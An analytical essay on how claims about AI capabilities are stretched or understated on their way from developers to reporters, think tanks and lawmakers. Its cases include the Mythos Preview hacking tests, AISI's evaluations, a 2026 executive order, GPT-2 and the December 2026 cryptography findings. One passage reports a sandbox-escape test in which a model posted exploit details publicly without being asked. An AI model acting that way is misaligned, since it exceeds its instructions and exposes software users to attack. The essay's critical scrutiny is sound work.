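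Their post reports other limits. The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them, though it did write nearly a dozen working exploits that chained flaws together to give an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was not critical, and the testers thought it would be hard to exploit. The search that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

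Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the testers could not responsibly describe them, and they acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints of documents. Once the testers release a report, anyone can check that it is the one they had in April. Until then, a hash reveals nothing about a document's contents, and according to a footnote, the files could even be empty.

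### Thousands of flaws, 198 reviews

Carlini and colleagues also wrote that they had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. The model assigned the severity ratings. Human security contractors had reviewed 198 reports, giving exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of them and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini's team extrapolated that, if the results held for the rest, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. They said they were "unable to state with certainty" that the flaws were that serious.

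The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% range for sampling error is about 4 points either way, from 85% to 93%. That seems precise enough to support a claim about thousands.

But this calculation assumes that the contractors reviewed a random sample, and Anthropic had sent them the most severe bugs first. The worst flaws may also be the easiest to rate. If anyone on the internet can take over a server without a password, two experts will probably both call that critical. They have more to disagree about with less severe bugs, and the 4-point range doesn't apply to those. Reviewing another thousand of the worst bugs would narrow the range without making the sample representative. Agreement would also be artificially high if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

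Later figures show how much this mattered.

| When | Who rated the flaws | Which flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's contractors | 198 reports, most severe first | Same rating as the model in 89% |
| May | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| About five months after launch | The software's maintainers | Those with ratings from both the model and a maintainer | Model rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers 51.3% |

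The May figures come from Anthropic's first update on the project, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). They don't include the rate of exact agreement, but it was at most 62.4%, since any flaw that kept its exact rating also stayed high or critical. If the 198 reports in April were all rated high or critical too, exact agreement fell by at least 27 percentage points, about six times the sampling error.

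The last row is from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Maintainers know better than an outside firm whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also play down flaws in their own work. The comparison covers only the minority of findings whose details were public by then, so it can't be generalized to all findings.

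Even so, the claim of "thousands" has held up fairly well. By 22 May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. The model's severity ratings were too high, but applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 flaws it had rated high or critical still gives nearly 3,900. This projection again assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

### The launch text and "tens of thousands"

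In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic drops the hedge about severity and presents the projection as a finding, writing that the model "has already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". Anthropic also omits the words "when directed by a user to do so" and says instead that the model found nearly all the flaws without human steering. That is consistent with the technical post, where "autonomously" means without help after the first request, but someone who read only the launch statement wouldn't know there had been a request. The statement links to the post, which includes the missing conditions.

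Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, gave a reporter a bigger number. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* quoted the phrase "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and said the model could find that many. The claim was about what the model could do and may have included minor flaws, so it doesn't strictly contradict the testers' "thousands". But no published count supported it at the time.

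Anthropic's online dashboard now allows a rough check of Graham's "tens of thousands". On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from its search of open-source software. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has produced, before anyone has sorted or checked it. The total also includes findings by other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. If the rest were confirmed at the same rate, nearly 36,000 would be real and Graham's number would be right. But the firms still give priority to the most serious reports, so the rate may be lower for the rest. Their confirmed total also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many of its reports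 duplicated one another. Graham's April guess is now plausible but unconfirmed.

The same Axios article said that the model reproduced vulnerabilities and wrote working demonstrations on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. This is its score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, in which the model receives a description of each flaw and has to trigger it. A reader who isn't told this could take 83.1% for the model's success rate against any software.

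### The bank chiefs' meeting

On launch day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of America's largest banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. The notice was short, but many of them were already in Washington for another event. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed the meeting from its own sources.

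No outside organisation had yet published its own test of the model. Anthropic's system card had a page on tests by unnamed external partners, but Anthropic wrote it. The company had also briefed officials privately before the launch, so Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public did. Nobody has published what the two men told the banks.

Little of the public evidence concerned banks, and Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's examples involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser exploit that would let one website read data from another, such as "the victim's bank" in the testers' example. The meeting was not necessarily an overreaction, because a warning can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a statute. Urging banks to check their defences does little harm if the threat turns out to be smaller than feared, but a delay could do much more if it doesn't.

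Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News on 10 April that the steps to keep everyone safe included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had figured everything out. Anthropic, by contrast, had presented the restriction as its own decision, to last until it had better safeguards, and Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. In Hassett's account, the government had a part in the decision and officials would judge when the restriction should end. The two sides may have had a private understanding, but neither published one.

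### What the think tanks changed

Policymakers often learn about a technical result from a think tank. Two American think tanks, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published articles that relied on Anthropic's documents. The table compares these articles with the other early versions of the claim.

| Version | Keeps | Drops | Adds |
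|---|---|---|---|
| Launch text | Flaws in every major operating system and browser | "When directed by a user"; the doubt about severity | Certainty about "thousands" |
| Graham in Axios | The ability to write exploits as well as find flaws | The 198 reviews | "Tens of thousands" |
| Bloomberg | "When directed by a user to do so" | Any count of the flaws | Nothing |
| CSIS | "Thousands" of serious flaws; the 72.4% success rate | The user's direction; the conditions of the Firefox test | "Autonomously" |
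| CFR | Thousands of flaws, 99% of them still unpatched | The user's direction; the order to escape a sandbox | "Taught itself" |

*Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein's article for CFR, changed the claim the most. Goldstein wrote that the model had developed its abilities "without any direction from Anthropic’s engineers", and according to the introduction it had "taught itself to hack". Carlini and colleagues had said only that nobody explicitly trained the model for hacking and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Goldstein's wording suggests that the model took up hacking on its own initiative. But later in the article, Goldstein describes engineers asking the model for an exploit in the evening and finding one in the morning.

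Goldstein also quoted the words "27-year-old" from the technical post but applied them to an operating system instead of the bug the testers had found.

The article also says that the model escaped its sandbox, connected to the internet and posted details of what it had done. According to the system card, a simulated user had told an earlier version of the model to try to escape and to message the researcher in charge, and it did both. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked, which worried Anthropic. Because the article leaves out the instruction, a successful test looks like a rebellion, and readers can't tell that the real misbehaviour was the posting.

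CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* is calmer but has some of the same omissions. It says that the model "autonomously identified and exploited" flaws in every major operating system and browser. This mostly matches the technical post, although Anthropic's staff worked with the model to make some of the browser exploits more severe. The article gives the 72.4% success rate without mentioning that the flaws were already known, that they were all in one browser's code engine and that the sandbox was missing. Yet it argues that fears of AI-driven attacks are "misplaced", because criminals mostly use AI to carry out familiar attacks faster and more cheaply. A reader who checks only this cautious conclusion will miss the overstated test result.

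Anthropic had already had to correct similar claims among its own staff. In the first weeks of internal use, some employees said that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some of the apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic published this in the system card's chapter on AI research, which reporters interested in hacking had little reason to read.

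### The British tests

Britain's AISI had tested the model before its release and published the results afterward in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 10% to 60%.

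The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that, once it had such access, the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". AISI could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk. An official who repeats "AI took over a company network" should add that the network had no active defenders.

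AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result was little evidence that factories and power stations were safe. AISI then received a newer version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six on the company network could be chance, but the first successes on the industrial simulation are harder to dismiss. Anyone still citing the earlier failure by then was understating what the model could do.

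Graham had forecast that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to release similar models. In the May results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. By that measure, a rival had matched the earlier version in about a month.

AISI's main finding was "a step up" in a field already improving rapidly. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word doesn't appear in AISI's post.

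### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' best argument was that Anthropic was asking for a lot of trust. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the "thousands" rested on 198 reviews and that Anthropic sells its services to the companies and governments it was warning. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained in May that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

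Some of the criticism was inaccurate. The Tom's Hardware article said the model had been unable to exploit any of the Linux flaws it found. That is true of the remote flaws, but the next paragraph of Anthropic's post describes Linux exploits that worked. The article also said a test on 7,000 pieces of software had produced only ten severe vulnerabilities. In fact, the testers had made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 projects. They used this test to compare models, and the "thousands" came from a different search.

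The number of patches is a poor measure of what the model can find. In April, VulnCheck counted 40 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that were credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Glasswing. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, so a count in the first weeks was bound to be low. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 12%. About half of those reports had gone out since late summer, which explains only part of the shortfall. Anthropic said in May that it was adding to the load on already overwhelmed maintainers. The low patch rate is bad for security and could mean that many of the reported flaws are minor, but it doesn't show that they aren't real.

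The results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are better evidence for the sceptics. Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl's code, and the maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. According to Garrity, three of the others were false alarms and one was a bug that didn't affect security. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

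But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. The result shows that Mythos Preview added little where other tools had been thorough, and most software has been checked far less. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Quoting only one of these results would underrate the model in curl's case and overrate it in Firefox's.

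Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, separated two abilities that most retellings had merged. To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Even three months is a real jump, but "seven months ahead" sounds far more exact than it is when quoted without the interval. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months, so the two ranges overlap.

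Epoch also explained why some people's results, though reported correctly, had shown no difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch could not say how large an advance the model was in finding flaws. Twenty-one major organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples, although recognising a flaw in a short piece of code may be easier than finding it in a whole program.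 Epoch's best guess was that the model's advantage here was fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

Schneier had written that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. Epoch's evidence supports doubting the size of the difference, but not denying that there is one. Anthropic's launch text claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It was right about exploits, but claimed more about discovery than the public evidence supported.

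### The order of 2 June

By early May, the Trump administration was drafting an order on AI and cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported on 8 May that the order would not require government approval for new models. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the draft to concerns about powerful systems and named Mythos as the example.

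Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with AI executives watching. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who write on law and technology for Lawfare, report that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and thought it "could have been a blocker" (Seddiq, 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*).

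He signed a very similar text twelve days later.

| | Draft of May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Not among the officials consulted | Added |

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called the shorter access period the only substantive difference. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) also counts the addition of the Commerce secretary as a difference, and says that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing one unnamed source, credits the 30-day limit to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. The order also states that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

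The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", the kind that developers are invited to share early.

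The order relies on only a modest version of the claim. It justifies these steps by saying that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", as quoted in DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). For that to be true, some models must have become much better at hacking and others must be likely to follow. AISI's tests supported both points before Trump signed, and Epoch's review supported them nine days afterwards. The main provisions would make just as much sense if the model had found 1,000 serious flaws as if it had found tens of thousands, and they don't depend on whether the model taught itself to hack.

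The inflated versions may still have made officials more anxious to act. The public record doesn't show whether they did, because Anthropic was also briefing the government in private, and nobody outside knows which account officials believed. The people who fought over the draft argued about delays, competition with China and how much say the government should have. They don't seem to have disputed the test results.

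As a result, the one number that changed had no visible connection to the evidence. No published test of Mythos Preview implies that 30 days is enough or that 90 is too many. The most relevant figure is how long repairs take. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by the model took two weeks to patch on average, well under 30 days, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow ones, and the true average is longer. Thirty days is probably too short for volunteers to fix the flaws a model finds, though it may be long enough for the government to assess the model's capabilities.

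The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) produced a short briefing whose notes link to the order itself and, for Mythos, to a World Economic Forum article. That article is another retelling, so a legislator who wanted the evidence behind the order would again have to look further to find the Firefox test or AISI's results.

The order improves on the 10^26 rule in one respect, because it directs agencies to measure what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. But the tests are classified, so when an official tells Congress that a new model is above or below the government's threshold, the public will have no description of the test to check the statement against. In April, by contrast, anyone could compare Goldstein's article with Anthropic's post and find the missing instruction in a few minutes.

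## Recognising claims that are too weak or wrongly dismissed

People who have seen claims become exaggerated on the way to a legislature may make the opposite error and discount everything AI companies say about their own models. For example, when OpenAI's Kevin Weil withdrew his Erdős post in October 2025, it was easy to conclude, wrongly, that AI couldn't do original mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures seven months later.

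### Why companies and officials understate

A company avoids the cost of stronger safeguards if it finds that its model falls just below a capability threshold, so it has a reason to interpret an unclear test that way. Its lawyers have a reason to soften frank warnings, because a plaintiff could later quote those warnings as proof that the company knew of a danger.

Secrecy about unreleased models can mislead the public for months. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The public learned of this in December. VandeHei also writes that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but doesn't name the models or the sources. If that is right,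 anyone who judges AI by the products on sale will tend to underestimate it.

Official bodies understate AI capabilities for different reasons. About a hundred experts wrote the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, with advice from a panel that some 30 governments nominated. Wording that so many people can accept is likely to be mild, and it takes time to agree on. Work on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 two weeks later, and Bengio had to add a note about it before the report came out in January 2025.

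The second edition followed in February 2026, and its summary of cyber risk is noticeably firmer.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity | Find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code |
| Who was using it | State-sponsored attackers were exploring it | Criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using it |
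| Whether it helps attackers or defenders more | Unclear | Still uncertain |

Much of the change reflects better models and new attacks, so the 2025 wording may not have been too weak when the experts wrote it, but it became too weak while people were still quoting it. The 2026 wording also aged quickly, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Bengio's team had already begun publishing shorter updates between editions because a yearly report couldn't keep up. The cutoff date for evidence in any official assessment matters more than its publication date.

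A report can be cautious about the overall risk and still be careless with individual numbers. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which AI found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The organisers had planted those vulnerabilities, and the figure combines the results of all the finalist teams.

### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for a page or more. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said the company was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. OpenAI released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

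The announcement also described the model's limits. GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. According to a footnote, staff had picked the published samples by hand.

The Guardian's headline was that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". OpenAI hadn't used that phrase, and "dangerous" by itself suggests something worse than spam. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of similar coverage. Later retellings often dropped the "may" and OpenAI's doubts about its decision.

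OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges that other developers had released larger models by then, and explains that the company kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10 in a survey by researchers at Cornell.

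OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of the August edition, made the stronger claim of no malicious uses. According to the same summary, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

The critics were right on two points. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up, and OpenAI had published no evidence that anyone could run a successful disinformation campaign with GPT-2. The replications also showed that withholding the model could only delay others from getting a similar one, as OpenAI had expected.

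OpenAI was right that fluent text would become cheap to produce and that people would abuse it. In May 2024 it reported shutting down five covert influence operations that had used its later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the principle of considering misuse before release, which doesn't depend on GPT-2 proving harmful. The low rate of misuse can't show whether delaying the full model was necessary, because the public didn't have it for most of the period OpenAI studied.

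People now often cite GPT-2 as an example of crying wolf. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both signed the 2019 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, so the comparison was obvious when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026. That history is a fair reason to examine their claims more closely, but it doesn't justify ignoring tests by other people. Britain's AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, whereas no government had a comparable body to test GPT-2.

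### Forecasts scored against results

If commercial interest in AI were the main source of error, people with no product to sell should predict its progress well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is one large test of this. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. They answered 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

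Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate across all 38 questions, which covered AI as well as subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy. Both groups underestimated progress on four prominent questions about AI.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The level models reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
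| The level they reached on MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The level they reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Longterm Wiki takes the averages to suggest that superforecasters systematically underestimate AI progress, but four questions are weak evidence of a systematic error. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, and they were far from it. Anyone who underestimated the general rate of progress in 2022 would have missed on all four questions, so the table is closer to evidence of one large error than of four separate ones.

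An earlier exercise produced errors in both directions. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best model reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. But they expected 70.4% on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, and the result was 66.6%. Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code was also too optimistic for the industry as a whole. This record is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will soon stall on a benchmark, but not a reason to add a fixed amount of progress to every forecast.

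Accurate statements about AI's failures go out of date in the same way. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but no plausible revision explains a rise of more than 90 points. "AI fails 95% of research-level mathematics problems" was a reasonable summary of the test in July 2025, but repeating it without a date in September 2026 was badly wrong.

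Astra solved only two of the 68 open problems that Thomas Bloom chose for a separate test, so it would be just as wrong to infer from 97.6% that it can solve nearly any problem in mathematics.

### A rule for weighing an interested speaker

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a claim is true once someone has made it. The calculation uses three numbers: the probability that the claim was true before the person spoke (the prior), how often they would make the claim if it were true, and how often they would make it if it were false.

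*P*(true | claimed) = *P*(claimed | true) × *P*(true) / [*P*(claimed | true) × *P*(true) + *P*(claimed | false) × *P*(false)]

Suppose a company says its new model can do a certain task, and new models have been able to do similar tasks in 20% of cases. The company claims success in 90% of the cases where its model can do the task and 30% of the cases where it can't. Out of 100 cases, the model can do the task in 20, and the company claims success in 18 of them. It also claims success in 24 of the other 80. So 18 of its 42 claims, or 43%, are true.

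| Speaker (invented numbers) | Makes the claim if true | Makes the claim if false | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, but restrained by the facts | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Says it either way | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Loses by saying it | 40% | 4% | 71% |

The second speaker's claim is worthless as evidence, so it leaves the probability at 20%. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a reason to go back to the other evidence. It is a reason to think the claim is false only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false, which is a much stronger accusation. The third speaker's example shows why a company's damaging admission deserves attention, even if the company often keeps quiet about such things.

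A secretive company's silence is only weak evidence that it doesn't have a dangerous model. If the company would say nothing in 90% of cases where it had one and 95% of cases where it didn't, its silence lowers a 20% probability that it has one to about 19%.

A second speaker like the first, with independent evidence, would raise 43% to 69%. One who merely repeats the first speaker adds nothing.

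All these percentages are guesses, and most of the disagreement is about how often the speaker would make the claim if it were false. That rate should be lower when outsiders can quickly check the claim, as they can with a score on a public benchmark. It is hardest to estimate when the evidence is secret.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the affected methods. They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption and signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The statement uses "Super Intelligence" throughout because it is the Trump administration's term for AI, not as a finding about how intelligent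 the models are.

The wording varied a good deal over the next few days.

| Source | How serious | What to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Joint government statement | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | An immediate but narrow threat would fit these words |
| NSA's own release, same day | "A significant threat" | This covers the discoveries and quantum computers together |
| Futurism headline | Labs "have broken major encryption protocols" | NSA's release doesn't contain "broken" or "major" |
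| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | The companies found the weaknesses and assess them too |
| VandeHei | Not cracked, but plausible with enough computing | The sources are unnamed |

The second row comes from NSA (2026) and the third from Tangermann's article *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026). Tangermann notes further down that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough.

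Part of the confusion is over the word "broken", because a reader who hears only that word can't tell whether an attack is practical. The best publicly known attack on P-256, an elliptic curve that much of the internet uses to protect connections and verify identities, takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack taking 2^100 steps, even though a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to carry it out. They would also call it broken if the attack took 2^80 steps, which the same machine could finish in two weeks.

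No public evidence does so either. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA, another common method, might be fine for now. Soghoian (2026) collects other accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both methods were affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h asks how badly and answers "No idea".

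These accounts provide less confirmation than several independent reports would, because Valsorda was interpreting a public document, Prince was giving precautionary advice, and Schneier's source may have heard the same briefing as Prince. The official statements also overlap, since the government made its assessment in consultation with the companies.

The companies' actions are better evidence of the danger than the way they describe it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately, and that they were moving their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. The move is expensive, and a company that had invented the danger for publicity would have little reason to make it. Existing worries about quantum computers could explain some of the hurry, but probably not such a sudden change of schedule.

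| Question | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|
| Did the companies find real weaknesses? | Very probably |
| Can anyone use them against ordinary users today? | Probably not, but this rests on trust in the companies and the government |
| Which method is affected? | P-256 is the best guess |
| How much weaker is it? | Unknown |
| Are the new post-quantum standards affected? | No public evidence suggests so, and the companies say they aren't |
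| Has another country found the same thing, or did NSA already know? | Unknown |

People could also dismiss the secret findings by confusing them with Anthropic's published work. On 30 November the company released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST, the US standards agency, then said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. As Soghoian points out, NIST seems to have been responding to the published papers, so quoting its statement as an answer to the secret findings would understate the problem.

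Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put few people at risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys within hours. The AES result only made an attack faster, so checking it required experts or a formal proof, and experts would still have to confirm that the proof proved the right statement.

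The companies could offer similar evidence for the December findings without revealing how they made them, for example by solving a small puzzle that outsiders set. But a solution would confirm which method was weak, which could itself help an attacker decide where to look. Withholding the details is reasonable, though it also prevents the public from checking whether the companies and the government have judged the severity correctly.

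Outsiders disagree even about what happened to the research. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already shut the work down. The companies do not mention a pause in their joint statement.

NIST has promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older methods, which may soon make some of this easier to judge. If it retires 256-bit elliptic curves well before RSA, that would support Valsorda's reading. If it treats them alike, Prince's broader warning would look more likely.

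## Stating and passing on a claim so that its uncertainty survives

Readers of the December 2026 statement on cryptography had to guess how likely a serious attack was, because the US government described the danger only in words. American intelligence analysts had caused the same problem in March 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department planner asked what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planner and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the same sentence. Their lowest answer was 20 to 80 and their highest was 80 to 20.

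### Putting numbers beside the words

Kent responded with a table that matched five phrases to odds, and other organisations have since written their own. US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

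| Phrase, or its nearest equivalent | Kent | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | None | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | None | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

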